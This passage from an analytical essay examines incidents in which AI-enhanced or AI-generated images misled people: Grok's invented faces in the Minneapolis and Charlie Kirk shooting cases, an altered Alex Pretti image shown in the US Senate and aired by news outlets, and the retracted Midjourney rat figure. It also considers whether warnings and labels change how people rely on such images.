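Enhancing a picture can sometimes help with identification. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that enhancement considerably improved the performance of face recognition software on degraded pictures, but it also calls for tests on authentic forensic images, so the improvement may not carry over to real cases. A degraded photograph still contains some information about the whole face, unlike a photograph of someone wearing a mask. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) bases the conclusion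 in its title on a large-scale test of commercial tools on masked faces.

### Suspects and masked officers

Cooper and Farid were responding to an incident in Minneapolis. On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good, and people on X asked Grok to remove the agent's mask in a frame from a bystander's video. The face Grok invented spread with the name Steve Grove. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* that angry posts then targeted at least two men of that name who had nothing to do with the shooting, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune.

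People who called for the man in the picture to face justice evidently believed it showed what the agent looked like. Whether the picture caused the accusations is less certain, because Brumfiel could not establish where the name came from. But Tuquero (2026) points out in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that the gun-shop owner resembles the face, so the picture may have made the accusation against him more convincing. Neither report mentions a warning that these users had seen.

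An enhanced picture can also make people doubt a correct identification. After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, the FBI published blurry photographs of a person of interest, and X users asked Grok to enhance them. Grok produced a picture of a different-looking man, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. When the police released a photograph of the man they had arrested, people compared it with Grok's picture and claimed that the police had the wrong person. They pointed to differences in the mouth, chin and nose, but had not checked whether Grok's picture was genuine.

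A local sheriff's office had helped to spread that picture by posting a version with a Grok watermark on Facebook, calling it a "much clearer image of the suspect". Comparing it with the FBI's version would have taken less than a minute. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* notes that the picture had a distorted flag on the shirt and a watch not seen in any of the FBI's photographs.

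The office later added a disclaimer but refused to take the picture down, explaining that it does not delete posts. By then it knew that the picture was AI-enhanced, so it was keeping the picture public despite a warning. In the disclaimer, the office mentioned possible distortions of the glasses, shirt and skin texture, but not that the face might belong to nobody, which is what someone trying to recognise a suspect most needed to know.

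Officials gave a clearer warning during the search for the gunman who attacked Brown University in December 2025. Columbia Gorge News reports that the Providence police chief asked people not to trust the AI-generated pictures then circulating online. People on X falsely accused a student, but *Misinformation complicated Brown University shooting probe* (McCarthy, 2025) traces that accusation to posts that put photographs and videos of the student beside genuine police footage. The incident therefore doesn't show that people ignored the chief's warning, though it does show that people also misidentify suspects from real footage.

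Some of the best-known mistakes involved publishing a picture without inspecting it. After immigration agents killed the nurse Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, somebody used AI to sharpen a blurry video frame. *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti* (Thompson, 2026) describes the result, which included an agent with no head and no hands. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture on the floor of the US Senate. His office told AFP that staff had not realised until afterwards that it had been edited (*'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026).

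The staff presumably thought the picture was a photograph, so they were not deciding whether to trust an AI system. The invented details also made little difference to the senator's speech, which condemned killings that real footage had recorded. They mattered more to people on social media who used the picture to argue that Pretti was holding a weapon, although the verified video shows a phone.

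The news channel MS NOW made a similar mistake with an AI-altered portrait of Pretti. It told Snopes that it had taken the picture from the internet without realising it was altered, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). A label that stayed attached to the file might have helped both organisations, because neither had used the tool or seen any notice that came with it.

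Kay Burley, a former Sky News presenter, shared the picture of the Minneapolis shooting as a "deeply troubling image". Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* reports that when someone replied that AI had generated it, Burley answered that there is a difference between a photo and an image. Her answer makes it hard to tell whether she had believed the picture was an accurate record.

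### The rat figure

In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article by Guo, Dong and Hao on the stem cells that produce sperm. One figure showed a rat with genitals larger than the rest of its body and had labels such as "testtomcels" and "dissilced". The three had disclosed that they made the figures with Midjourney, another image generator. Readers ridiculed the figure online, and the journal retracted the article within days.

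The publisher, Frontiers, said that one of the reviewers had raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for changes, although people often cite the figure as proof that scientists no longer look at what AI produces. The authors did not respond to the request, and the journal published the article anyway. A reviewer told the news site Vice that he had assessed only the science, and that the publisher had to decide whether AI-generated figures were acceptable.

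The reviewer's concerns were a far better warning than the note that Midjourney had made the figures, because they were about these figures and came from a person with relevant expertise. The output was also obviously poor, since anyone who can read English could see that the labels were nonsense. But the editors are very unlikely to have believed that rats look like that. They relied on the picture only by printing it, as the textbook publisher did.

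A stronger notice about Midjourney would probably not have helped, because the journal already had a specific objection and failed to act on it. Frontiers said it was investigating how that happened. The obvious remedy is a rule that the journal can't publish an article until its authors have answered the reviewers.
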